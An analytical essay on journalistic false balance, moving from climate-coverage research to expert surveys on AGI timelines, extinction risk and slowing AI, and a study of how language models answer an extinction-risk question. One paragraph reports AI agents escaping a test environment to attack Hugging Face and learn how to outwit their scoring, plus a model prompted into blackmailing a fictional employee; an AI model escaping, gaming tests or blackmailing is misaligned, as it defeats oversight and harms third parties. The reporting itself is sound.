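In 1988 and 1989 most articles emphasized the human contribution to global warming, as most scientists did. Balanced accounts became common from 1990, the year the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) issued its first assessment. The newspapers gave doubters more space as the scientific case grew stronger. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change to the growing politicization of the issue and to a small group of sceptics who became regular sources. A 1995 Washington Post article, for example, quoted a weather forecaster who predicted that by 2000 people would probably see the man-made greenhouse theory as the century's biggest scientific gaffe.

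John Fleck, who blogs about science and the environment, accepts that the study found real problems in how journalists described the science. But in Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) he objects that it confuses scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. Boykoff and Boykoff treat mandatory and immediate action as part of the scientific consensus, so they count an article that weighs it against voluntary measures as biased. Scientists can estimate how much the planet will warm, but choosing between a legal limit and a voluntary scheme also depends on costs and on how people value them. Boykoff and Boykoff quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who says that giving both sides equal weight is a fundamental check on bias in political questions but causes problems in scientific ones. By that standard, the 52.6% figure for coverage of the science is good evidence of false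 balance, but the 78.2% figure for coverage of what to do about warming isn't.

Fleck had made another objection in Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), noting that surveys had repeatedly found the American public accepting that greenhouse gases were changing the climate. Newspapers may therefore have misled readers less than their articles suggest. Studying articles can't show how far readers were misled, so other researchers have run experiments on readers.

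### Effects on readers

In a 2013 study, Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke had participants read news articles about a link between vaccines and autism, which medical researchers have discredited. Some read only the dominant expert view, that there is no link. Others read a balanced version that also included claims of a link, and they came away thinking that experts were less certain and disagreed more. The psychologist Derek Koehler reviews this work in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016) and points out that the articles differed substantially in content and that readers had no other information to go on.

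He also reviews a study in which quoting an expert who disagreed had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed. In another, reading a pair of conflicting articles raised uncertainty about one issue but lowered it about another.

Koehler therefore gave his own participants the full distribution of expert opinion. He recruited 402 Americans online and analysed the answers of 393. Each saw one of four statements that a panel of leading US economists had judged, along with the percentages of the panel who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. Some also read a short comment from one economist on each side, and Koehler told them how he had chosen the comments. The last column below is calculated from his percentages.

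| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two random panel members share an opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
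| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

The comments made little difference to how people saw the two questions that divided the economists. But on the carbon tax and taxi fares, people who read the comments saw less agreement among the economists and were less inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. For the carbon tax, one economist had written "This is as clear as economics gets", and another had dismissed both approaches as ineffective. Readers saw one comment from each side, although the table on the same screen showed a split of 93 to 2.

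Koehler found the same pattern in three experiments with film reviews, where participants estimated a film's overall score from a count of good, mixed and bad reviews. Reading the best and the worst review made participants less able to tell films that critics agreed were good from films that divided critics. The drops were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations, and the largest came when participants had to rate, and therefore read, each excerpt. Koehler concedes that the effect is not large. In the economics experiment, one of his three measures of perceived agreement showed no reliable difference on its own.

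He offers several explanations without choosing between them. People may not take enough account of how the comments were chosen. In an earlier experiment, people who watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard judged guards in general by him, even when they knew he was unusually cruel. Two opposing comments may also pull estimates towards the middle, or seeing a conflict may lower people's confidence in everything they have read.

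Koehler leaves open how false balance affects people with firm opinions, since most people don't feel strongly about taxi fares. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) found that coverage giving contrarians and climate scientists an equal voice lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus on climate change. The drop was larger among supporters of free markets, who may have been more willing to believe that scientists were divided.

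Misinformation about the experts has a similar effect. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes a reanalysis of two American experiments in which people saw a fabricated petition suggesting that thousands of scientists rejected human-caused climate change. In the first experiment, 207 people read a message about the scientific consensus, and some of them then saw the petition, which lowered their estimate of how much scientists agree. The fabricated petition is a harsher test than a balanced article, which can quote everyone accurately and still mislead readers.

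### Weight-of-evidence reporting

Reporters can avoid false balance without leaving dissenters out. In 2005 Dunwoody proposed weight-of-evidence reporting, in which journalists describe the opposing views but also "find out where the bulk of evidence and expert thought lies" and tell their audience. An article on vaccines could quote a doctor who suspects a link with autism, then say that nearly all medical researchers reject the link and explain why. Counting experts is quicker than explaining the evidence, and Skeptical Science's *Reasons to avoid false balance and fake debates* recommends either one. But a count alone doesn't let readers judge whether the majority has good reasons.

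*When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments on climate change that tested this remedy. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view appeared alongside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Estimates did not drop among people who then read a statement about the weight of evidence, and some of their beliefs and perceptions moved closer to the consensus. Northwestern University (2022), where Rapp works, publicized the study as a warning against "bothsidesism", the popular name for false balance.

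Koehler's results seem less encouraging, since his participants underestimated agreement even when they had exact percentages. But he compared people who read the percentages and comments with people who read only the percentages, while Imundo and Rapp tested what a statement adds for people who have already read contrarian views. The two results are consistent if a statement corrects most of readers' misperception and opposing quotes then bring some of it back. Leaving out the quotes might give readers the most accurate picture of expert opinion, but they would not learn why anyone dissents.

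Other experiments that Koehler cites suggest that vague wording, such as calling someone "one of the few who disagrees", doesn't entirely remove the effect. Numbers shown with a photograph of a scientist or a group of scientists representing the majority did more to change people's own beliefs about vaccines than numbers alone did.

The BBC adopted a version of this approach. In 2011 its governing body, the BBC Trust, published an impartiality review that suggested some of the BBC's science coverage had fallen into false balance. The broadcaster then began workshops for its reporters. According to PsyPost, staff learned that including a wide range of views doesn't by itself make a programme impartial and can produce false balance. In its 2014 follow-up, the Trust said it wanted programme makers to try to establish where scientific agreement lies and "make that clear to audiences". In *The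 Distorting Reality of ‘False Balance’ in the Media*, vanden Heuvel praised the BBC for taking meaningful steps against a common fault.

Physics Today's *New public editor at New York Times engages the false balance conundrum* quotes the New York Times's public editor at the time on how the newspaper had changed its wording. On evolution, it wrote that there was "no credible scientific challenge" to the theory. On climate change, it had moved towards stating in its own voice that mounting evidence indicates that humans are the cause, without dismissing the sceptics altogether.

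### When the charge is sound

Most people can't examine the evidence on a specialist subject themselves, so a news report of a dispute may be the only evidence they have. According to *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, a philosophy article, people who receive a falsely balanced report may therefore be reasoning well when they conclude that the evidence is divided. To establish false balance, a critic has to show that the report invited this conclusion and that the conclusion was false.

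The conclusion can be false only if evidence bears on the question at all, and if that evidence favours one side. The reporter is responsible only if the presentation suggested that the sides were about equal. That gives three conditions:

1. The question is factual.
2. The evidence, or the opinion of qualified people, is lopsided.
3. The presentation suggests parity.

| Report | Factual question? | Lopsided support? | Suggests parity? | False balance? |
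| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A climate scientist and a sceptic debate whether people are warming the planet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two campaigners debate whether abortion should be legal | No | Does not apply | Yes | No |
| Two economists debate whether a higher minimum wage costs low-skilled jobs | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| An article quotes two economists on a carbon tax and prints the 93-to-2 split | Yes | Yes | No | No |

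The question of what is causing global warming meets all three conditions. Koehler cites several counts in which about 97% of scientific reports and of climate experts support a human cause. Yet in the summer of 2018 BBC Radio Cambridgeshire planned a debate on "Is climate change real?" and invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to argue with a man who denied climate change. Read refused and wrote that the matter was as settled as whether smoking causes cancer. The station found a replacement and went ahead, seven years after the BBC's own review.

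A debate about whether abortion should be legal fails the first condition. The answer depends on how people weigh the moral status of a fetus against a woman's right to decide, and expert agreement could not settle that. Equal time is a fair way to present such a dispute, but moral debates can also include factual claims. If one speaker says that abortion causes breast cancer, which major medical bodies reject, a presenter who treats that claim as one of two equal opinions creates false balance about cancer, though not about abortion law.

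Koehler's minimum-wage question is factual, because employment either falls or it doesn't, but it fails the second condition because the economists split 38% to 36%. An article that quotes one economist from each side reports that division accurately. An article that quoted only one side would mislead readers about as much as a balanced article on climate does. A two-sided article should also mention the 27% who were uncertain, because two opposing quotes leave them out.

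The second and third conditions can be met to different degrees. A report that suggests an even split understates the majority's share by 10 percentage points if experts divide 60 to 40, and by 47 if they divide 97 to 3. Nobody can say exactly when a simplification becomes a distortion, but a critic who calls both cases false balance should admit that the first is a much smaller fault.

### Which experts count, and whether they are right

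The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which Boykoff and Boykoff had named among the lobby groups that influenced US climate policy, accused them of arguing for censorship. CEI's *Journalistic Balancing Act?* says they forgot why newspapers exist. The censorship charge has little force against weight-of-evidence reporting, which publishes the dissent and adds how many experts share it, though it would have some force against a rule that kept dissenters out of the news.

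A better objection is that somebody has to decide which experts to count, and that person may be biased. Merkley (2020) found that Democratic-leaning news outlets stress the expert consensus more than Republican-leaning ones do on issues where Republican leaders resist it, and that the pattern reverses on issues where Democratic leaders resist it. The choice of group can also change the result. A count of scientific opinion on the climate that includes everyone with a science degree will include chemists and engineers, while a count of one small specialism may include only people who joined it because they already believed it was important.

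But reporters who quote one person from each side have also chosen their experts, and readers can't see how. McCarthy's *What's Wrong with Bothsidesism?* quotes the press critic Jay Rosen, who calls it reckless to retreat into "he said, she said" when the evidence allows a judgement. Reporters can reduce the bias by saying whom they counted and by checking whether other reasonable choices give a similar answer. They don't need to be scientists to do this. Fairbank's *Should Science Journalists Know Science?* rejects the dominant view that competent science journalism depends on scientific knowledge. If reasonable ways of counting give very different answers, a critic who alleges false balance hasn't shown that opinion is lopsided, so the charge fails.

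The consensus can also be wrong. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium was responsible, and in 2005 they won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. A reporter following Dunwoody's advice in 1984 would have written that most specialists rejected the idea, then explained what the two researchers had found. That report would have been accurate and given readers a reason to watch for further results.

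Giving both sides equal weight would also guard poorly against such mistakes. Suppose that when experts agree this strongly, they are right nine times out of ten. Readers who give the majority view a 90% chance would average a Brier score of 0.09, against 0.25 for readers who always treat the two sides as equally likely. The first group would be badly wrong about the ulcers and still do much better overall.

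That calculation depends on the assumed success rate, and agreement doesn't always deserve so much trust. A hundred scientists who all relied on the same flawed dataset provide little more evidence than one. Some people may also take near-unanimity as a sign of a conspiracy. A reporter can address both concerns by explaining how the experts reached their view, especially whether independent groups got the same result and whether earlier predictions came true. If the experts haven't been able to test their predictions, the reporter can still truthfully say that most of them agree, but readers have less reason to think the majority is right.

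## How far the false-balance charge applies to AI futures

Critics on both sides of the AI debate accuse the media of false balance. Some think journalists are too sceptical about the prospect of powerful AI, and others think they are too respectful of warnings about extinction. The two charges mostly concern different claims, and each is justified for some of them.

### Charges from both directions

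In his essay *The media reckons with AGI*, written for Nieman Lab's predictions for 2025, Shakeel Hashim fears that journalists are repeating with AGI the mistake they made with climate change. Hashim edits Transformer, a publication about AI, and directs grants at Tarbell, which funds AI reporting. He writes that journalists spent decades on "both-sidesism" after the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that man-made climate change was real and potentially catastrophic. He says most journalists now greet AGI with "an eyeroll and a scoff" and dismiss it as marketing, although people at AI companies sincerely expect to build it soon.

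The parallel is limited because Hansen was describing warming that scientists had already measured, while Hashim was describing a machine that did not exist yet. Hashim concedes that the companies' staff could be wrong, as earlier predictors of AGI were. A newsroom that scoffs at AGI also isn't practicing false balance, because it leaves one side out instead of giving both equal standing. Hashim wants more coverage of AGI and wants the possibility taken seriously, and neither requires a consensus that AGI is near.

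Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who runs the newsletter "AI Panic", makes the opposite charge. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, she reviews a 2026 documentary in which the director Daniel Roher, an expectant father, asks prominent people whether AI will ruin his child's future. She objects that the film puts Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Weiss-Blatt introduces as "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". The film leaves out Yudkowsky's proposal that governments be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. It also places the campaigner Tristan Harris between the optimists and the pessimists, though his organisation received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work that included coordinating messages about existential risk.

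Weiss-Blatt's complaints about missing background are fair. But to show false balance, she would have to show that qualified opinion is heavily against the warnings, and she doesn't say how many researchers share them. She also chose an easy opponent in Yudkowsky. Her argument from credentials wouldn't work against Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, who said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

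Max Read, a journalist and tech critic, thinks newsrooms have been too credulous about AGI. In *Q&A* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review interview, he says the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest American papers are "unquestionably non-skeptics". Ezra Klein and Kevin Roose of the New York Times had just told readers to take AGI's approach seriously. Read's main objection is that "AGI" has no widely accepted, measurable definition, so he thinks journalists who announce its arrival tell readers little and help AI companies raise money. He would rather they report on what AI is already doing in business and politics.

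Hashim and Read give opposite descriptions of the same profession a few months apart. Someone could settle the matter by classifying a sample of articles, as Boykoff and Boykoff did for climate change, but neither offers a count. It is easier to check whether the claims themselves meet the first two conditions for false balance, that the question is factual and that support is lopsided.

### What AI systems can do now

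Claims about current abilities pass both tests most easily. METR estimates the length of software tasks an AI model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a human expert. On 20 April 2026 the best model could handle tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. On 8 May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, which could handle tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Researchers can reasonably doubt that METR's tasks resemble ordinary work, but it would be false to say that experts disagree about whether AI is improving.

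Some incidents are equally well established. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, says that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test scored them and outwit it. Weiss-Blatt rightly objects when someone in the film says a model learned "on its own" to blackmail a fictional employee, because the researchers had worked through hundreds of prompts to produce that behaviour. Her objection doesn't apply to the Hugging Face attack, because the staff running the test didn't know about it while it was happening.

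Researchers disagree about how far current methods can go. Of the 103 researchers Cybernews surveyed in October 2026, 52.4% said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods were enough, and 26.2% said they might be, according to Playtech. An article that quotes one researcher from each side represents this sample fairly. For superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human experts, the share expecting to need a breakthrough rises to 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Writing only that "experts disagree" about superintelligence is accurate but omits which way most of them lean.

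### Whether qualified people fear a catastrophe

People can dispute the odds of a catastrophe and still agree on how many researchers worry about one. The best evidence on that number is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the fourth round, which the group conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

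Survey respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in the 2023 round, 38% to 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. More than 40% of the Cybernews respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher.

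The survey's weak point is its 10% response rate, because researchers who think about catastrophe may have been more willing to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. Still, about 760 researchers gave a figure of 10% or more. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have given a lower figure, those 760 would be nearly 4% of everyone invited. That assumption is extreme, so the real share is probably much higher.

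The sample also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at those venues. There is little sign that they worry less than the researchers in the sample. Hsiao (2026) reported in *AI researchers urge international safeguards* that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of such companies called for an international framework that could slow development if risks outpaced human oversight. But signing such a letter doesn't commit anyone to a probability of extinction.

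Another study that Portfolio mentions seems to point the other way. Of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked to answer in their own words. Both findings can be true, because a researcher may give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud. AI Impacts found similar priorities in its survey, where 83% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

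Reporters need to check what a survey means by "catastrophe". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. But the threshold was roughly a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so one very expensive cyberattack could qualify, and the experts may have been thinking of something far milder than extinction.

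Surveys show that many qualified people take the risk of AI catastrophe seriously. A journalist who calls this fear a fringe view is therefore wrong, and Hashim's charge is sound on this point. It is also wrong to answer "experts disagree" when the question is whether many experts take the risk seriously.

### When AGI will arrive

Forecasts of AGI differ at least as much in what they describe as in when they expect it.

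| Respondents and date | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts: published AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts: same survey | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI experts, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
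| Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same event | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Cybernews: 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 22.3% say it exists; another 43.7% say within five years; 3.9% say never |
| Metaculus users | First "weakly general" AI system | Median June 2028 |

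The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably take over every occupation, so the dates should be close, but they are 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the same problem in the 2023 round, with 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. An article that says "researchers expect human-level AI by 2042" should therefore specify which question they were answering.

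Read's complaint that the term AGI means nothing has some support here, but forecasters can define it. The institute's definition requires a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is far more demanding than the Cybernews definition, which helps explain why most Cybernews respondents expect AGI within five years or think they already have it, while the institute's median expert doesn't expect it until 2050.

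The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance and, if it does arrive by then, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%. The chance reaches 50% around 2057, about seven years later than in the claim that "experts expect AGI by 2050". This calculation is approximate, because medians of many people's answers don't have to combine exactly.

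Strictly, the experts were forecasting that more than half of their own panel would agree that AGI exists. A similar question had caused confusion in an earlier wave, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress in 2030, then presented the answers as probabilities. Expecting 30 out of 100 panelists to choose "rapid progress" is different from giving rapid progress a 30% chance, since a forecaster could be certain that the panel will split 30 to 70. After titotal and other critics explained the error, the institute revised its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*.

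The choice of experts matters too. The people Hashim had in mind worked at AI companies, and many of them expected AGI within two years. According to Portfolio, the median expert on the institute's panel expects much less progress than the companies' leaders do. Those leaders have a stake in the outcome, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that academic surveys may also be biased, because they may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

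Even a carefully chosen panel of experts disagrees widely. In 2025 the institute asked how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040. One quarter of the experts gave about 81% and another quarter gave about 30%. The question was unusually clear, so vague definitions can't explain the difference.

So no date has lopsided support, and "experts disagree" is accurate but incomplete, because the extremes have few defenders. Hardly any of the Cybernews respondents said that AGI would never come. Yann LeCun, whom journalists often quote as the sceptic, thought by the time of Hashim's essay that it would arrive within a decade or two. An article that pairs "AGI in two years" with "AGI never" makes the second view look far better supported than it is. An article that presents two years as the settled view of experts is no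 better, since the institute's panel expects AGI to take much longer.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have often underestimated how quickly benchmark scores would rise. The median expert in the institute's spring survey expected the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The early Mythos result of 3.1 hours came 18 days after the survey opened, with more than seven months of the year left. Superforecasters did no better, with a median forecast of 3.5 hours. Soon after an earlier survey closed, a model reached the panel's 2030 forecast for the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro.

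Experts have also raised their expectations of AI as a whole. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked its panel to rate AI's impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2059, 2047 and finally 2042. The steady shift to earlier dates suggests that the early answers were too cautious, though different people replied each time and nobody yet knows the right date.

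Enthusiasts have made the opposite mistake about larger milestones. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, Metaculus users expected the first weakly general AI system in about 2026, but their median later moved to June 2028. Progress in 2025 was also slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario, according to its writers' own grading of their predictions. In August 2026, however, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that the same group's timelines had become slightly shorter and that the group was somewhat more confident in them. The forecast centered on a system so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. Such a system could arrive years before AI that outperforms professionals in every office job.

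Hashim's company sources gave themselves two years, until about the end of 2026. Whether they were right depends on the definition. About a fifth of the Cybernews respondents would say they were. Under the institute's definition, the median expert still expected to wait more than twenty years.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), which reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, is a useful check on the common joke that AGI is always twenty years away. Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance and 2040 for a 50% chance. No such machine existed by 2022, an outcome that a 10% forecast makes 90% likely. The 2040 date is close to AI Impacts' 2042, although the definitions differ. The mean answer for a 50% chance was 2081, because respondents could name any year up to 5000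 and a few very late answers pulled the average up. A reporter could therefore have accurately quoted either 2040 or 2081 from the same survey.

Some forecasts fail to resolve for reasons that have little to do with the forecaster's judgement. The institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute didn't count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models. Someone who had predicted early government intervention was close to right, but their forecast is still unresolved.

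The record gives reporters good reason to distrust both "experts always underestimate AI" and "AGI never comes when they say". Experts underestimated AI's test scores, and some forecasters were too early in predicting when those scores would turn into broader milestones. Both errors justify giving wide date ranges, but they don't justify leaving the dates out.

### How likely extinction is

Newspapers often report a 10% chance of extinction as if it were one estimate. It is several, and they describe different events.

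| Respondents | Event | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts: 1,321 researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts: researchers, December 2024 | Same event | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people by 2100, if AI progress is slow | Median 2% |
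| Same experts | Same event, if AI progress is rapid | Median 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |

Aaron Scher told TVW that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all." The number is right, but the question AI Impacts asked also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power. Some respondents may think that outcome much more likely than extinction.

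The median rose from 5% to 10% between the surveys, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, which is probably a better guide to how much researchers had changed their minds. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. In the later survey, 51% of the answers to the three versions were 10% or higher, so the median only just reached 10%.

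Critics have also attacked the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the 2023 survey's framing and to the attention that speculative futures take from present harms such as discrimination. Grace and colleagues tried several wordings, and the share of researchers giving at least 10% never fell below 38%, which answers the charge that one loaded phrase produced the result. But AI researchers might still answer differently, as members of the public did, if asked for odds in the form "1 in X".

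The Harvard figure shows that the choice of respondents matters. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, and their median was about ten times the researchers' 5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, and partly to a change in wording and the two years between the surveys. Interviews with insiders have a similar bias. SMARTmania describes a series by the non-profit Palisade Research in which Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented.

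Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, which the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) examines, also sounds like the surveys' 10%. But AI Impacts set no deadline and asked about a broader event. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median probability, assuming rapid progress, of 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050 for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Hubinger gives a higher probability to a far worse event within a shorter time. He may have better information, but his view isn't the typical one. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, was less specific, and now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers,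 2026).

The institute's two scenarios help explain why experts differ. In the slow one, AI is still a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is five times higher in the rapid scenario, so two people who accept both estimates could still seem far apart if one expects slow progress and the other rapid. An interviewer could find this out by asking each of them how soon they expect AI to match the best humans.

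Experts mostly agree on some versions of the extinction question and are divided on others. Few researchers think extinction or permanent disempowerment is more likely than not, since only 26% gave it at least a 25% chance. Few seem to think it is impossible either. But they disagree about whether the risk is closer to 2% or 20%, and the evidence for any figure is thin. "Experts disagree" is accurate but leaves out that most of the disagreement is between small and moderate probabilities.

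Part of Weiss-Blatt's charge is therefore sound. A film that uses someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain to represent the worried half of the field exaggerates what most worried researchers believe, and viewers would learn more from someone who thinks the risk is 10%. But pairing Yudkowsky with someone who sees no danger would mislead viewers in both directions. Removing the warnings would be worse, since about half of the surveyed researchers put the risk at 10% or more.

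Reporters can be candid about ignorance and still say where opinion lies. A September 2026 Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, asks whether AI will kill us all. It calls "nobody knows" the best answer, then adds that AI probably won't but the odds are worryingly high, and goes on to the Forecasting Research Institute's estimates. Hinton did much the same when he told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk and that 10% seemed reasonable. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered AI Impacts' question, so it adds no independent group of experts.

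### Whether to slow down

Whether governments or companies should slow AI development is partly a question of values, so giving both sides equal time is usually fair. People who agree about every probability can still differ over how much present benefit to give up for future safety.

Researchers in the AI Impacts survey were almost evenly split on which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In December 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%. Researchers were far less divided on AI safety research, with 72% in favour of more.

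By October 2026 the Cybernews respondents leaned towards caution. Almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace, according to Alliancy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) presents such results as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of campaigners. The results may reflect the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation, which came between the two surveys. But Cybernews surveyed only 103 people and asked what should happen instead of what would make them optimistic, so the figures can't show how far researchers as a whole have moved. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

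The debate also contains factual claims that reporters should check separately. Weiss-Blatt warns in her review that the Chinese government is "racing ahead" while Western filmmakers give airtime to people who want AI stopped. Evidence can help assess whether China would keep going during a Western pause, which matters to the decision. Reporters can also check a claim made in the film by Connor Leahy, who advocates a 20-year pause, that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt replies that existing laws on consumer protection, discrimination and privacy already apply to AI. An editor who treated both statements about regulation as opinion would create false balance about the law, even though coverage of the dispute over a pause should present both sides.

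"Experts disagree" is therefore accurate about whether to slow down, and it sums up nearly all the 2024 figures show on that question. But researchers' views on pace don't simply follow from whether they fear catastrophe. In the AI Impacts survey, 51% gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance, and only 34% preferred a slower pace. Unless very different groups answered the two questions, at least one researcher in six saw a substantial risk and still didn't prefer a slower pace.

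## Hedging by chat models

A chat model, meaning a language model trained to answer users in conversation, may say that experts disagree about AI because the evidence in its training data is divided, or because its developer rewarded even-handed answers on every awkward subject. The wording is the same in both cases, so researchers have to look at the model's other behavior to tell them apart.

### One question to 241 models

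In November 2026 Julian Kauk of Friedrich Schiller University Jena published *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. He took the question about extinction or severe disempowerment word for word from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers and sent it to every suitable model on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. He analysed the answers of 241 models from 33 developers.

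Each model had to give a probability, a range that it was 90% confident contained the probability, the most likely cause from a list of four, and an explanation of up to 150 words. Many models have a setting for how much reasoning they generate before answering. Kauk ran each model at every available setting, five times per setting, for about $35 in total.

| | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 241 language models, 2026 |
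| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

The typical model gave twice the researchers' median, but the researchers' mean is higher than the models' because some researchers gave very large figures. The researchers' answers are more spread out partly because each researcher answered once, while each model's figure is an average of five runs. Judging by the reliability figures Kauk reports, single answers from the models would vary only about a quarter more than the averages do, so the researchers' answers would still be about four times as spread out as the models'.

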